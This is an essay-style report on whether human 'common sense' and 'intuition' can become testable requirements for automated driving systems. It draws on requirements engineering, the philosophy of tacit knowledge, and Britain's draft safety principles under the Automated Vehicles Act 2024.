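# Can common sense and intuition be made verifiable requirements for automated driving systems?

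## What the words mean and what a verifiable requirement is

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, without a human supervising, within limits that its maker states in advance. It must steer, brake, accelerate and signal, and also make the judgements a human driver makes, such as what a cyclist ahead is about to do. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles that require authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. A UN regulation of June 2026 also requires performance that matches or exceeds that of a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026).

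Researchers working for Britain's Department for Transport asked members of the public in a series of workshops what a careful and competent driver does. Many of the answers were easy to check, like signalling and not speeding, but others were "common sense" and "intuition". The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) says that these qualities "cannot be easily defined by objective measures". It also reports that the public wanted concrete, measurable behaviours instead of abstractions, and that the need for them is greatest with these two traits. It isn't obvious that a standard can include common sense and intuition and still be measurable, as people want.

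### Two qualities, two examples

In this report, common sense means everyday knowledge of how the world and people work, applied to a driving situation that no specific rule covers. Intuition means a fast judgement that something is about to happen, often based on small cues in others' behaviour. This definition of intuition is close to what workshop participants had in mind when they said that good drivers can tell from small things other road users do that something might happen. Participants did not define common sense, but some urban drivers described something close to it when they counted the ability to handle "grey" areas and unusual events as part of competence.

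A driver who stops at a flooded road may be using common sense. Suppose that after a night of heavy rain, she comes to brown water covering both lanes of a country road. She can see the road come out on the far side, her map shows it as open, and there is no sign telling her to stop. She stops anyway because she knows that water hides whatever is under it, that a flood can carry away a road surface, and that a map drawn last year can't show what happened last night. She also knows that a detour would take ten minutes, while driving into a washed-out section could injure or kill her. Very little of this knowledge is about driving, and she would use most of it if she were walking.

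Drivers sometimes react by intuition. For example, a pedestrian walking along the pavement glances over his shoulder at the traffic, and the driver behind him lifts off the accelerator before the pedestrian has turned towards the road. Or a car waiting in a side street edges forward half a metre, and a driver on the main road gets ready for it to pull out. Asked why, either driver may say "I just knew". The first driver may instead say "he looked round", but it's hard to tell whether the glance caused the reaction or the driver came up with a plausible explanation afterwards. Philosophers use the term "tacit knowledge" for knowledge that people show in what they do but can't fully put into words.

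Common sense and intuition would show up differently in a test. At the flood, the driver has plenty of time, so the test would depend on which action she chooses. In the glance example, it would depend mostly on when she acts. Braking half a second after the pedestrian steps out is an ordinary reaction, so she would have to slow before the step to show intuition. Many real cases involve both qualities. When a ball rolls out from between parked cars, a driver who brakes at once for a child who hasn't appeared yet has to know that a child may follow the ball and act on that knowledge quickly.

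### Requirements, verification and validation

The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) defines a requirement statement as an "agreed-to obligation" to perform some function or possess some quality, within specified constraints and with acceptable risk. In NASA's checklist *How to Write a Good Requirement*, "shall" marks a requirement, "will" marks a fact or a declaration of purpose, and "should" marks a goal. "The vehicle should show common sense" is therefore a goal, and a vehicle would not fail a test for missing it. Under the same checklist, engineers state what they need and leave open how the product will provide it. For example, they can require the vehicle to stop before a flood, but specifying a particular water sensor would be a design decision.

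NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* distinguishes verification, which checks that a product meets each of its "shall" statements, from validation, which checks that it does the intended job in the intended surroundings. A product can pass one and fail the other. Suppose the requirement is that the vehicle shall stop at a row of traffic cones, and it passes verification by stopping at every row on the test track. If it then drives into a flooded road where nobody has had time to put out cones, it fails validation because the requirement was the wrong one. Much of what people mean by common sense is coping with cases that the rule-writer didn't think of, which makes it awkward to put in a list of rules.

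The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an ADS is designed to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, lists restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics. One system's ODD might be motorways in daylight and dry weather, and another's might be the streets of a single city at any hour. A requirement on an ADS applies inside its ODD, so the ODD also determines the range of conditions that test results must cover.

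### Four conditions

For an ADS, a requirement is verifiable if it meets four conditions:

1. It describes an observable behaviour, something that a camera, a data log or a person at the roadside could register.
2. It has a stated pass criterion, which everyone knows before the test begins.
3. It leads to a repeatable verdict: other competent assessors with the same evidence would reach the same result.
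4. There are grounds for extending the result to situations that nobody tested.

NASA's checklist covers most of what is needed for a repeatable verdict. Engineers use it to check whether they have a way to measure compliance, whether they can state the criteria, and whether anyone could misread the wording. It also lists "unverifiable terms" to keep out of requirements, including "adequate", "appropriate", "robust", "quickly" and most other words ending in "-ly". The list also includes "safe", which one rural driver in the British workshops proposed as a more measurable word than "careful", objecting that "careful" was a matter of opinion.

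Naming a test method doesn't make a vague requirement verifiable, because someone still has to say what result would count as a failure. A presentation at the INCOSE symposium (2010) warned that projects often treat the choice of a method, such as inspection or simulation, as the sole evidence that a requirement is verifiable.

Repeatable verdicts on driving are hard to get, even when the driver is human. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) points out that a driving examiner looks for violations of their own interpretation of the Highway Code, Britain's official book of road rules. The duty to take "reasonable care" is even more open to interpretation because its meaning depends on social norms, which can change.

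The demand for grounds to extend a result matters most for an ADS. Situations on the road vary too much to test exhaustively, as Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) observe about autonomous systems in general in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*. Every test programme therefore covers only a sample of situations, and somebody has to argue that the results extend to the rest. A steel beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine, but driving situations can't be ranked by difficulty in that way. A vehicle that copes with a junction that looks hard to people may fail at one that looks easy.

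Mathematical proof can avoid relying on a sample of behaviours, but it applies to a model of the system, and the property to be proved must first be written down. *System Design in the Era of IoT* (2018) reserves the word "verification" for methods that seek exhaustivity, meaning that they cover every possible behaviour of the model, whereas testing covers a selection. The same work examined a list of high-level driving competencies from the California PATH project and judged that breaking them down into formal, checkable properties seemed an insurmountable problem. That judgement may have been too pessimistic, because researchers have since expressed some driving rules in logic, although anyone who formalises a rule still has to decide what it means.

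### The flood, written two ways

Here is a requirement that a well-meaning official might draft: "The vehicle shall use common sense near standing water."

The requirement doesn't describe an observable behaviour. Stopping, turning round, waiting for another car to try first and creeping through in the wheel tracks of a lorry could each be sensible, depending on the water. It also has no pass criterion, because it contains no depth, distance or speed. Two assessors who watch the same vehicle creep through behind a bus could easily disagree about whether it showed good judgement or was lucky, and the wording wouldn't settle the matter. A pass at one flood also gives no grounds for expecting a pass at the next. The vehicle may have responded to the water, a reflection on it or the brake lights of the car in front, and the requirement doesn't specify which of these the tester should vary.

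The requirement "The vehicle shall not enter water deeper than *D* centimetres", with a number in place of *D*, specifies an observable behaviour, since the wheels either go in or stay out, and a pass criterion. (NASA's checklist prefers positive wording, such as "shall stop before".) The verdict becomes repeatable once the requirement also specifies whether *D* refers to the deepest point on the vehicle's path or the depth at the edge. A tester can also make a reasonable case that the result extends to other floods by varying the colour of the water, the light and the slope of the road.

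The gain in verifiability comes from replacing common sense with a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one nobody can measure directly. The proxy is narrower than common sense, partly because the rule covers only water. The driver who stopped at the flood would also have stopped for a fallen power cable or a road surface that sagged in the middle. Each of those hazards would need its own rule, and the list has no obvious end.

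The other problem is that a tester can measure the water's depth with a pole, but the vehicle has to decide from the edge. The driver in the example stopped because she couldn't tell how deep it was. A better rule might be: "The vehicle shall stop before standing water unless it has established that the depth along its whole path is less than *D* centimetres." This captures more of her reasoning, but the vehicle would stop at every murky puddle, and some workshop participants didn't want an ADS so cautious that it frustrated everyone else. So there also has to be a rule about when stopping is wrong, and a way to settle conflicts between the two rules.

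A manufacturer could legitimately try to avoid this problem by excluding flooded roads from the ODD, but the vehicle would still have to detect that it had reached one, which was a large part of the problem. Leahy and colleagues ask for methods that can distinguish a system that has left its operating limits from one whose internal model misrepresents where those limits are.

### Why engineers find "reasonable" hard to write down

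Verification specialists say much the same in more general terms. *Grand Challenges* sets out the consensus of a working group within the IEEE, the international engineers' association, with members from industry, universities and government. Leahy and colleagues write that we expect human decision-makers to do what is reasonable, but that what is "obviously reasonable to humans" is very difficult to formulate as a set of requirements for an autonomous system. This is a position paper with no experiment behind the claim, so the claim is only experienced opinion. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) had already called the lack of actionable and unambiguous requirements a significant bottleneck for verification.

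*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) gives the most convincing explanation of the gap. In traditional systems, designers often under-specified what they expected of the pilot, driver or operator. A car maker could write requirements for the brakes and the steering and rely on the driver for the rest, including the sense to cross onto the wrong side of the road when an obstacle blocks the lane and the other side is clear. When software takes over the driver's job, the requirements for that job are incomplete.

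A requirement can set a target for results instead of describing behavior, but verifying that target can take a lot of driving. Leahy and colleagues give the example of fewer than one accident per million hours of driving, in daylight, on major highways. This has an observable event and a pass criterion, and with an agreed definition of "accident" the verdict is repeatable. If accidents occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one per million hours, that chance has to fall to 0.05 at λ = 10⁻⁶, which takes about three million hours without an accident. A thousand vehicles driving ten hours a day would need 300 days. A large company could manage that, but Leahy and colleagues object that the public would be sharing the road with an unverified system during such testing.

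Engineers therefore refine the target. They work out how reliable the sensors, the control software and the brakes must each be for the whole vehicle to meet it, and they test the parts. This refinement tends to stall when the requirement involves judgement. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a rule that a vehicle which sees a pedestrian should stop at least ten feet away. The rule splits into three problems: how the system perceives a pedestrian, what it decides on recognising one, and how it carries out the stop. If "a pedestrian" is changed to "a pedestrian who is about to step out", the stopping problem stays the same, but the perception problem now requires a definition of "about to", and the obvious candidates are poor. If the trigger is a glance towards the road, the vehicle will brake for everyone who looks round at a noise. Using a foot leaving the kerb instead makes the rule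 verifiable, but it no longer captures the intuition. The car edging out of a side street is a bit more tractable because half a metre of movement can be measured, though drivers also creep forward just to see past a hedge.

### Specifying, recognising, predicting

Whether common sense and intuition can become requirements depends on three questions. Can anyone specify the quality by writing down the behaviour and the pass criterion? Can people recognise the quality and agree on when a vehicle has shown it? Can anyone predict from observed cases that the vehicle will show it in a new situation?

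The answers can differ. A panel of experienced driving examiners might agree almost perfectly on which drivers in a hundred video clips showed good judgement, but be unable to specify the rule they were applying. Anyone can specify the water-depth rule, but a vehicle that satisfies it may still lack anything a person would recognise as common sense. Prediction can succeed without recognition or specification. An insurer with enough claims data could forecast a fleet's accident rate quite well with no view on whether the vehicles have intuition.

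Society mostly relies on recognising common sense in human drivers. An examiner watches a learner for a short time on ordinary roads, and the learner then gets a licence that also permits driving in floods, near funeral processions and around escaped cattle. The examiner can leave these situations out of the test because the learner has spent at least seventeen years among water, animals and other people. If an ADS drove the same route just as well, the examiner would have much less reason to assume that it could handle the situations left out.

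## Philosophical arguments about putting a skill into words

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that having a skill is different from knowing a set of rules. On his view, it is normal for an examiner to recognise good driving without being able to say what it consists of. If he was right, engineers can't get the complete rules of common sense by asking good drivers, because the drivers don't have them.

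### Ryle's regress and a reply

Ryle rejected the view that acting intelligently means first considering a rule and then obeying it. Suppose a driver slows down for a narrow bridge. On this view, her driving is intelligent because she first consulted a rule such as "slow down where the road narrows". But she can consult rules well or badly, since she knows hundreds and has to pick a relevant one in time. If picking it intelligently means first consulting another rule, about which rules to pick, then she has to consult that one intelligently too, and so on without end, so she could never brake. Because drivers do brake, Ryle concluded that some intelligent action doesn't start with a rule. He called the ability behind it "knowing how", and contrasted it with "knowing that", the knowledge of facts and rules.

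Ryle didn't think this made skill hard to detect. One shot in the bull's-eye may be luck, but a skilled marksman will hit near the centre again when the wind strengthens, the range changes or the target moves. An assessor can test a vehicle the same way. If it stops at one flooded road, she can test it again at dusk, on a slope, and behind a bus that drives straight through the water. Ryle's view offers her a sensible way to test for the skill, though not a written account of it.

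Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued the opposite in "Knowing How" (2001), claiming that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. They pointed out that Ryle's regress assumes people use knowledge of how to do something whenever they do it, and contemplate a fact whenever they use their knowledge of it. The first assumption is true only of intentional actions, since people digest food without knowing how. The second is false if contemplating is a deliberate act, since someone who turns a handle and pushes a door open uses the knowledge that the door opens that way, usually without stopping to think about it. If "contemplating" just means this automatic use of knowledge, it isn't an intentional action and needs no know-how of its own, so the regress doesn't start on either reading.

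Stanley and Williamson propose that a person who knows how to ride a bicycle knows a fact about some way of riding, namely that it is a way for her to ride. They discuss a difficulty with this using the example of Hannah, who can't ride. She watches a man cycle past and learns that his way of riding is a way for her to ride, but she still doesn't know how to do it. Stanley and Williamson answer that Hannah thinks of this way of riding as something she has watched, whereas a cyclist thinks of it practically, as something to do. Critics have complained that this practical way of thinking looks a lot like the know-how it was supposed to explain.

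Even if Stanley and Williamson are right, an engineer can't simply copy the driver's knowledge into a specification. The driver knows something of the form "*this* is a way to respond to a pedestrian who looks round", and a reader of that sentence doesn't learn what "this" is. A video would help, but it would leave the reader in Hannah's position. The two sides therefore disagree less about specifications than about knowledge. According to Ryle, no sentence states what the driver knows. According to Stanley and Williamson, one does, but reading it doesn't give anyone the skill.

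Stanley and Williamson also distinguish knowing how to do something from being able to do it. They say that a master pianist who loses both arms still knows how to play but no longer can. A requirement on an ADS should be about ability, because the safety of passengers and pedestrians depends on whether the vehicle slows down at the right moment, not on whether it counts as knowing how to.

### Polanyi's bicycle

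The philosopher Michael Polanyi began *The Tacit Dimension* from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". The blog post *tacit knowledge* (2020) lists abilities that people now call tacit knowledge, including recognising a face, catching a ball, touch typing and diagnosing a patient at a glance.

Polanyi also proposed a reason why people can't put some of what they know into words. In his account, we attend *from* many small clues *to* what they mean together. The philosopher Charles Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, illustrates this with a portrait of the American campaigner Ida B. Wells that an artist assembled from small historical photographs. Viewers see Wells from a distance, but lose sight of her face when they look at the individual photographs, which show other women. A person who turns to inspect the clues therefore stops using them in the way that produced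 the recognition. Lowney adds that Polanyi used "intuition" to mean spontaneously and unconsciously joining clues into a grasp of the whole.

This fits the driver who lifts off the accelerator before a pedestrian turns towards the road. His glance, his pace, the angle of his shoulders and a gap in the oncoming traffic may together have made him look about to cross. When she says afterwards that "he looked round", she may just be giving the clue that is easiest to put into words.

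However, "can't tell" can mean several things. Polanyi used cycling as an example of knowledge that riders can't state, and a few pages later stated the principle himself. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side. If she rides at speed *v* and leans at an angle α, the turn that balances the lean has a radius of

*r* = *v*² / (*g* tan α),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second and a lean of five degrees, *r* is about 29 metres, and at half that speed it is about 7 metres. A child who memorises the formula will still fall off, because she can't measure the angle and do the sum in time. An engineer can build the same relationship into the controller of a self-balancing bicycle. The rider's inability to state her skill therefore doesn't show that nobody can state what she does.

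### The learner driver who stops using rules

In *Mind over Machine* (1986) and related papers, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, described five stages by which people acquire a skill. One of their main examples is a learner driver.

A *novice* follows rules that she can apply without any experience, such as changing up to second gear at ten miles per hour. Because the rule doesn't vary with circumstances, she may stall on a steep hill. An *advanced beginner* also uses the sound of the engine, which she has learned from examples because nobody can define it for her. She starts to tell drunk or distracted drivers from those who are impatient but alert. A *competent* driver notices more than she can handle, so she picks a goal, such as getting across town quickly, and attends to whatever matters for that. A *proficient* driver who comes to a bend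 on a wet day feels immediately that she is going too fast, and then decides whether to brake or ease off. An *expert* takes her foot off the accelerator without having to decide.

The Dreyfuses claimed that experts stop using rules, rather than just using them faster, and respond to a situation because it resembles others they have met. The evidence is mostly careful description of what skilled activity feels like, which can't rule out that experts still follow rules too quickly to notice. But the claim does explain a problem that engineers ran into when they built "expert systems", programs made from rules that specialists gave in interviews. If the Dreyfuses are right, a specialist who has to produce a rule will fall back on the ones she learned as a beginner. A regulator who asked excellent drivers to write down their common sense might get back something close to the driving manual.

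### Riding in traffic

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2010) objected that the Dreyfuses treat handling traffic as simply the next skill to master after changing gear. Manufacturers have automated gear changing, which is much the same in every country, but Collins notes that nobody sells an equivalent device for handling traffic, which differs from country to country. He divides tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what keeps it unstated.

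Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but don't. They may be keeping it secret, or an expert may not realize that a listener needs it. An experienced driver may never mention that a bus is likely to pull out once its doors have closed, but she can say so if someone asks. Much of what the driver at the flooded road knew is like this, and she could explain it if asked the right questions.

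Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. Some drivers learned to brake just short of locking the wheels, by a feel that few of them could describe. Anti-lock brakes now do this for everyone. Collins counts balancing a bicycle as somatic tacit knowledge. He thinks that scientists can in principle explain such skills and that engineers can reproduce them, even when the explanation doesn't help a learner. A learner could balance by following the instructions if the bicycle fell slowly enough, as it would in very low gravity.

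Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals pick it up by living there. Collins gives the example of riding a bicycle in traffic. A cyclist at a busy junction has to make eye contact with drivers in a way that gets her across safely without inviting an unwanted response, and the right way to do this differs between Amsterdam, Rome and Delhi. On a visit to China in 2005, Collins was in a car whose driver crossed to the wrong side of an urban highway and left by the entry ramp, while oncoming vehicles moved to either side. The Chinese passengers treated this as normal. British drivers often flash their headlights to mean "after you", although the Highway Code says that a flash should only let others know you are there. In some other countries, it usually means "I'm not stopping".

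These stories are one traveller's observations. They make it plausible that driving conventions vary and that visitors can't learn them all from a rulebook, but they don't show that only a human could learn the conventions. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, also disputes Collins's claim that such knowledge belongs to a group. He argues that an account of how people learn from one another can explain everything Collins uses group knowledge to explain. If Turner is right, each driver has built up her own habits from the traffic she has met, and it becomes easier to imagine a machine doing something similar.

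### Driverless cars as a test case

Driverless taxis now carry passengers through ordinary city traffic, but Lowney says this does "not really" prove Dreyfus and Collins wrong.

According to Lowney, Dreyfus said that computers could never drive cars because they need explicit instructions, and driving relies on skills that nobody can put into that form. Computers no longer need explicit instructions, because artificial neural networks can learn from examples. These networks consist of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. For each training example, the computer compares the network's output with the desired one, and backpropagation adjusts the connections slightly to reduce the error. After many examples, the network may respond well to cases that weren't in its training, though nobody wrote a rule for them. Lowney compares this with a martial arts student who practises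 for months under a teacher's corrections until the punch comes out right. Driverless cars show that engineers can build a driver without first writing down everything a driver knows, but they don't show that learning alone is enough, because they usually combine learned parts with parts that engineers wrote by hand.

How Collins's claim has fared depends on the version. Lowney reports him as saying that computers would never drive in traffic to a destination. The blog post *New Work on Tacit Knowledge* (2010) reproduces a passage that is nearly as strong, in which Collins describes traffic conventions as "unknowable to any entity but humans". His book limits the claim to "the foreseeable future". When Lowney reviewed the book in the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2011), Collins replied that the book contained "no prophecy". He meant only that nobody would explain collective knowledge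 by incremental steps from what was then known, and he allowed that some genius might do it tomorrow.

Even the careful version looks weak as a forecast. Collins wrote that it was not "possible to imagine how to invent" machines that could make socially sensitive trade-offs, and driving in traffic was one of his main examples. Within about ten years, members of the public near Phoenix were riding in cars with nobody at the wheel. Engineers achieved this largely by adding data, sensors and computing power, which is at least close to the incremental progress he thought would fall short.

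Still, his book contains two replies that matter for testing. Collins says that a machine that answers questions from a giant table captures only a frozen moment of the language. He adds that if an attendant keeps the table up to date, the social understanding is the attendant's and the machine is a puppet. Companies with driverless fleets have attendants of a sort, since their engineers revise maps and software and their remote staff help vehicles that get stuck. Regulators have reason to care whose understanding a vehicle relies on, even if passengers don't, because a vehicle that passed its tests in one city in spring has shown that it could handle that city's conventions at that time, with that support. If the conventions change or the company cuts its remote staff, the result may no longer hold.

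The other reply is about what Collins calls "repair". People correct machines' mistakes so habitually that they hardly notice, and then credit the machine with the result. For example, a driverless car might stop halfway out of a side street because it can't tell whether an approaching bus will let it in. If the bus driver sees the problem, waits, and waves a cyclist round the front, the log will record a completed turn with no collision, even though the bus driver supplied most of the social skill. A tester can deal with this by repeating the turn with a bus that doesn't wait, or by counting how often other people have to brake or steer for the car.

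Collins and Lowney also disagree about whether a working driverless car makes driving knowledge explicit. Collins says people can make knowledge explicit in four ways: adding detail, translating it into another form, building a machine that does the task, or explaining it scientifically. By the third, a good driverless car has made some traffic knowledge explicit. Lowney replies that nobody can read the driving rules out of the layers of a trained network, so the skill is as hard to state as before. Each is right about a different sense of "explicit". A manufacturer can use a trained network that works, but a regulator can't take the wording of a standard from it.

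### Wittgenstein on applying a rule

The best-known reason for thinking that a skill can't be captured by adding clauses to a rule comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding two and has answered correctly in tests up to 1,000. Asked to go on, the pupil writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, he says that he is going on in the same way. The teacher can give him another rule that explains what "add two" means, but he could misapply that one as well, because no rule can guarantee how people will apply it.

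Collins gives the everyday example of the rule "do not walk too close to others in the street." How close is too close depends on the country, the time of day, how crowded the pavement is and who the other person is. Driving rules depend on context in the same way. "Keep a safe gap" needs a number, such as "two seconds". The gap should be longer on a wet road, so the rule needs a clause for that, and drivers then need to know whether a road that is drying in patches counts as wet. In heavy traffic a long gap invites other cars to cut in, which shortens it again, so the rule needs another clause, and drivers need to know what traffic counts as heavy. Logic can settle how the clauses combine, but somebody still has to decide what the words in them cover.

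Wittgenstein said that there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't another interpretation of it, and that people show this grasp in how they apply the rule from case to case. Most pupils who have had the usual training in adding 2, for example, write 1,002 after 1,000. An explanation of a rule is good enough when people who have received it go on in the same way, even if someone could in theory misunderstand it. So a written requirement doesn't have to be impossible to misread, as long as trained assessors apply it alike. Testers can check this by giving the same cases to several assessors.

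### The sceptical argument in steps

A sceptic can combine these ideas into one argument against verifiable requirements for common sense and intuition:

1. Good drivers have common sense and intuition that they can't fully put into words.
2. Writing more rules doesn't close the gap, because people need judgement to apply each new rule.
3. Therefore, nobody can write a complete statement of these skills.
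4. A machine can have a skill only if somebody has given it a complete statement of that skill.
5. A test can show that a machine has a skill only if the tester has a complete statement of that skill.
6. Therefore, no ADS can have these skills, and no test could show that it did.

Premises 1 and 2 are broadly right. Some of what drivers leave unsaid is relational, meaning an interviewer could draw it out by interviewing them, but the way a driver reads a pedestrian's movements probably isn't. Stanley and Williamson might object to step 3, since they think the skilled driver knows a fact. But nobody can convey that fact in writing, so the sceptic can still rely on step 3 for practical purposes.

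Premise 4 is false, because engineers can train a network to do things that they can't describe. Collins might say that such a machine only mimics the skill. Even if the sceptic is right about what counts as having a skill, a manufacturer can reply that the requirement concerns only what the vehicle does.

The argument fails most clearly at premise 5. People can't say how they recognise a face, but it is easy to test whether someone recognises her aunt. A tester can mix ten photographs of the aunt with ninety of other women of the same age and count the mistakes. The tester can learn which photographs show the aunt from whoever took them, without any theory of faces. Collins himself seems to accept that behaviour can reveal tacit knowledge. According to Lowney, he later proposed that a machine could demonstrate human common sense by passing a rigorous Turing test, in which a judge questions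 a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Polanyi thought that test irrelevant because a machine might fool the judge. He was concerned with whether the machine understands anything, but a vehicle can meet a driving requirement without understanding.

A tester can check for a skill without a description of it, as long as she knows the right answers, and these are easier to get for intuition than for common sense. Suppose she has 200 recordings of pedestrians who glance at the traffic, and the recordings show that 50 of them then step out. She could require the vehicle to start slowing before the step in at least 40 of those 50 cases, and to slow for no more than 15 of the 150 people who stayed on the pavement. Somebody has to choose the numbers and define "slowing", but nobody has to explain how a driver can tell who will step out.

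The flooded road is harder in this respect, even though the driver there can explain her reasons much better. If a surveyor found the next morning that the water was only ten centimetres deep, it still wouldn't have been foolish to turn back, because she couldn't have known. Whether her choice was sensible depends on what she could see, how bad the possible outcomes were and how inconvenient a detour would have been, and people have to weigh these up. So an answer key for common sense has to come largely from human judges, and it is only as repeatable as their verdicts.

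### What a finite test leaves open

The sceptic is right that if nobody can state a skill, no finite list of tests defines it. Wittgenstein's pupil got every answer right up to 1,000, but those answers were equally consistent with always adding two and with adding two up to 1,000 and four after that.

The number of such alternatives grows quickly. Suppose that only ten yes-or-no features of a situation matter, such as whether it is dark and whether there is a ball in the road, and that the vehicle either brakes or doesn't. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible situations. A tester who tries 1,000 of them and finds the right response every time has 24 left. The vehicle could brake or not in each of these, so 2²⁴ patterns of behaviour, nearly 17 million, fit her results, and only one of them is right in all the remaining cases. Real traffic has far more than ten relevant features, so a tester will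 see only a tiny fraction of the combinations.

Some of the 17 million patterns are more likely than others. A vehicle that has braked for a red ball, a blue ball and a football will probably brake for a tennis ball too. That inference relies on an assumption about what the vehicle has been responding to. It may have learned to brake for balls, for any small moving object, or on streets with parked cars on both sides. Statistical methods can be used to estimate how often it is likely to fail in situations drawn from the same source as the tests, but not to predict what it will do in a kind of situation that the source never produced. A tester can improve the inference by varying the conditions, as Ryle's example of the marksman suggests. She can roll the ball down a street with no parked cars, or blow a plastic bag across the usual one. Each variation rules out some of the explanations, and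 the vehicle's design may give her reasons to reject others.

With a written rule, the tester would at least know the right answer in every new case. "Add two" gives 1,002 after 1,000 even if no one has tested it, and a rule about water depth covers floods that haven't happened yet. Common sense has no such formula, so someone has to judge what a vehicle should do when it encounters a fallen power cable or a road that sags in the middle, and the tester still has to predict what it will do.

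## What the law asks for: a careful driver or an objective test

Legislators often have to regulate behaviour that they can't list in advance. They can set an open standard and leave somebody to judge whether each case meets it, or they can accept only tests whose result doesn't depend on who judges. Ordinary traffic law does both. If a motorist drives at 34 mph where the limit is 30, a calibrated speed gun can show that she broke the limit, and nobody has to judge how well she drove. If she passes a school at 28 mph as the children come out, she is within the limit, but a court could still find her driving careless. For automated vehicles, Britain and the United Nations have set an open standard. American law requires an objective test, but the US doesn't yet have one for how an ADS drives.

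### Britain's ten principles

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary decides whether a vehicle passes the "self-driving test". Its maker must have designed or adapted it to travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally. In deciding, the transport secretary must have "particular regard" to a statement of safety principles. The government published a draft of the statement in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* in June 2026 and consulted on it until 9 September.

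The choice of standard goes back to a 2022 report by the Law Commissions, the bodies that advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland. They considered three options. An automated vehicle could be:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who doesn't cause an accident through her own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

The options call for different evidence. The first relies on a picture of a good driver. The second requires somebody to decide who was to blame for each accident. The third is statistical, so a fleet could meet it while handling floods badly, as long as floods were rare. Everyone the Law Commissions consulted wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about anything more specific. The Law Commissions recommended that the minister publish a standard. When a previous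 government later proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against, and many asked what it meant.

The Act allows a standard higher than that of careful and competent drivers, but the draft sets it at "equivalent". The Department for Transport argues that this is already well above average, because average drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It also objects that nobody has defined a higher standard or shown how to measure one. That objection applies nearly as well to the standard it chose, since it reports that its call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving. A companion document, the summary of responses in the Department's *Automated vehicles* (2026), records that a few of the 80 respondents said "careful and competent" isn't an objective measure, and that court decisions on careless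 and dangerous driving don't supply an absolute standard either.

Most respondents described a careful and competent driver by listing behaviours. The department sorted these into five themes: vehicle control; anticipating, perceiving and reacting to hazards; obeying traffic rules; interacting with other road users; and adapting to road conditions. It then wrote ten principles, some of which cover matters specific to automated vehicles. Nearly all contain a phrase that somebody has to interpret.

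| A self-driving vehicle should… | Wording that calls for judgement |
|---|---|
| 1. follow traffic laws and the Highway Code | little in the principle itself, but some in the rules it refers to |
| 2. keep control at all times | "smoothly" |
| 3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively | "timely and contextually appropriate action" |
| 4. adapt to road and weather conditions | "safe margins" |
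| 5. behave predictably | "a way other road users understand" |
| 6. improve road safety for all | "disproportionate increase in risk" |
| 7. interact safely with all road users, especially those most at risk | "considerate" |
| 8. interact safely with emergency services | "responding safely" |
| 9. drive itself only within its design limits | "appropriate strategies" |
| 10. suit the territory where it operates | "sufficiently representative" |

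The third principle comes closest to common sense and intuition. "Predict" covers the driver who slows down at a glance, and "contextually appropriate" covers the one who turns back at the flood. But neither phrase has a pass criterion, and "appropriate" is on NASA's list of unverifiable terms. All ten principles also use "should", which NASA uses to state goals.

The department could fairly reply that it didn't write the principles as tests. They guide a minister who will also have results from simulations, test tracks and real roads. The government plans to consult separately on the details of authorisation, and officials have already adapted the framework that driving examiners use. A more precise criterion could still come from another document.

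One respondent suggested that an automated vehicle should perceive a hazard and respond in less than 1.6 seconds, which, according to the respondent, courts accept as a reasonable time for a human driver. A tester could measure this with a camera and a brake sensor, but she would have to decide whether to start the clock when the pedestrian glances or when he steps out, which is the same problem as defining "about to step out".

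### Why Britain refused a number

A respondent and a workshop participant each suggested a numerical target, such as *x*% fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance matching that of the safest *y*%. The Department for Transport rejected the idea, mainly because early deployments in Britain will be too small to show whether a vehicle has met the target.

A rough calculation supports this. Suppose that careful and competent drivers have one injury collision per million miles, a figure chosen only for illustration, and that the target is 20% fewer. Let *T* be the distance a fleet drives, in millions of miles. Human drivers would have about *T* collisions over that distance, give or take a standard deviation of √*T*. To conclude at the usual 5% significance level that the fleet is better than they are, a statistician needs to see fewer than *T* − 1.645√*T*. If the fleet really does have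 20% fewer collisions, it will have an 80% chance of coming in below that line when

0.8*T* + 0.84√(0.8*T*) = *T* − 1.645√*T*,

which gives a *T* of about 140. A pilot with 50 vehicles, each driving 30,000 miles a year, covers 1.5 million miles a year and would need more than ninety years. A company could bring evidence from a much larger fleet abroad, but under the tenth principle, any comparison with human drivers has to use comparable places and sufficiently representative British drivers.

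The department has other reasons. It would need a benchmark, but safety varies between types of road. Police collision records don't cover every collision, and some forces have had problems collecting data, which makes local comparisons unreliable. Collisions also happen after a vehicle goes on the road, whereas the minister has to decide beforehand.

These are good reasons not to make authorisation depend on a number, but weaker reasons to leave a number out of the annual monitoring, since a growing fleet will eventually drive enough miles to test it. The Act also requires the minister to frame the principles so that authorised vehicles make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The department expects this to follow if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, but only collision figures can test that assumption. A vehicle could signal, yield and keep its distance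 correctly and still have more collisions because drivers behind it don't expect it to stop where it does.

### The UN's competent and careful driver

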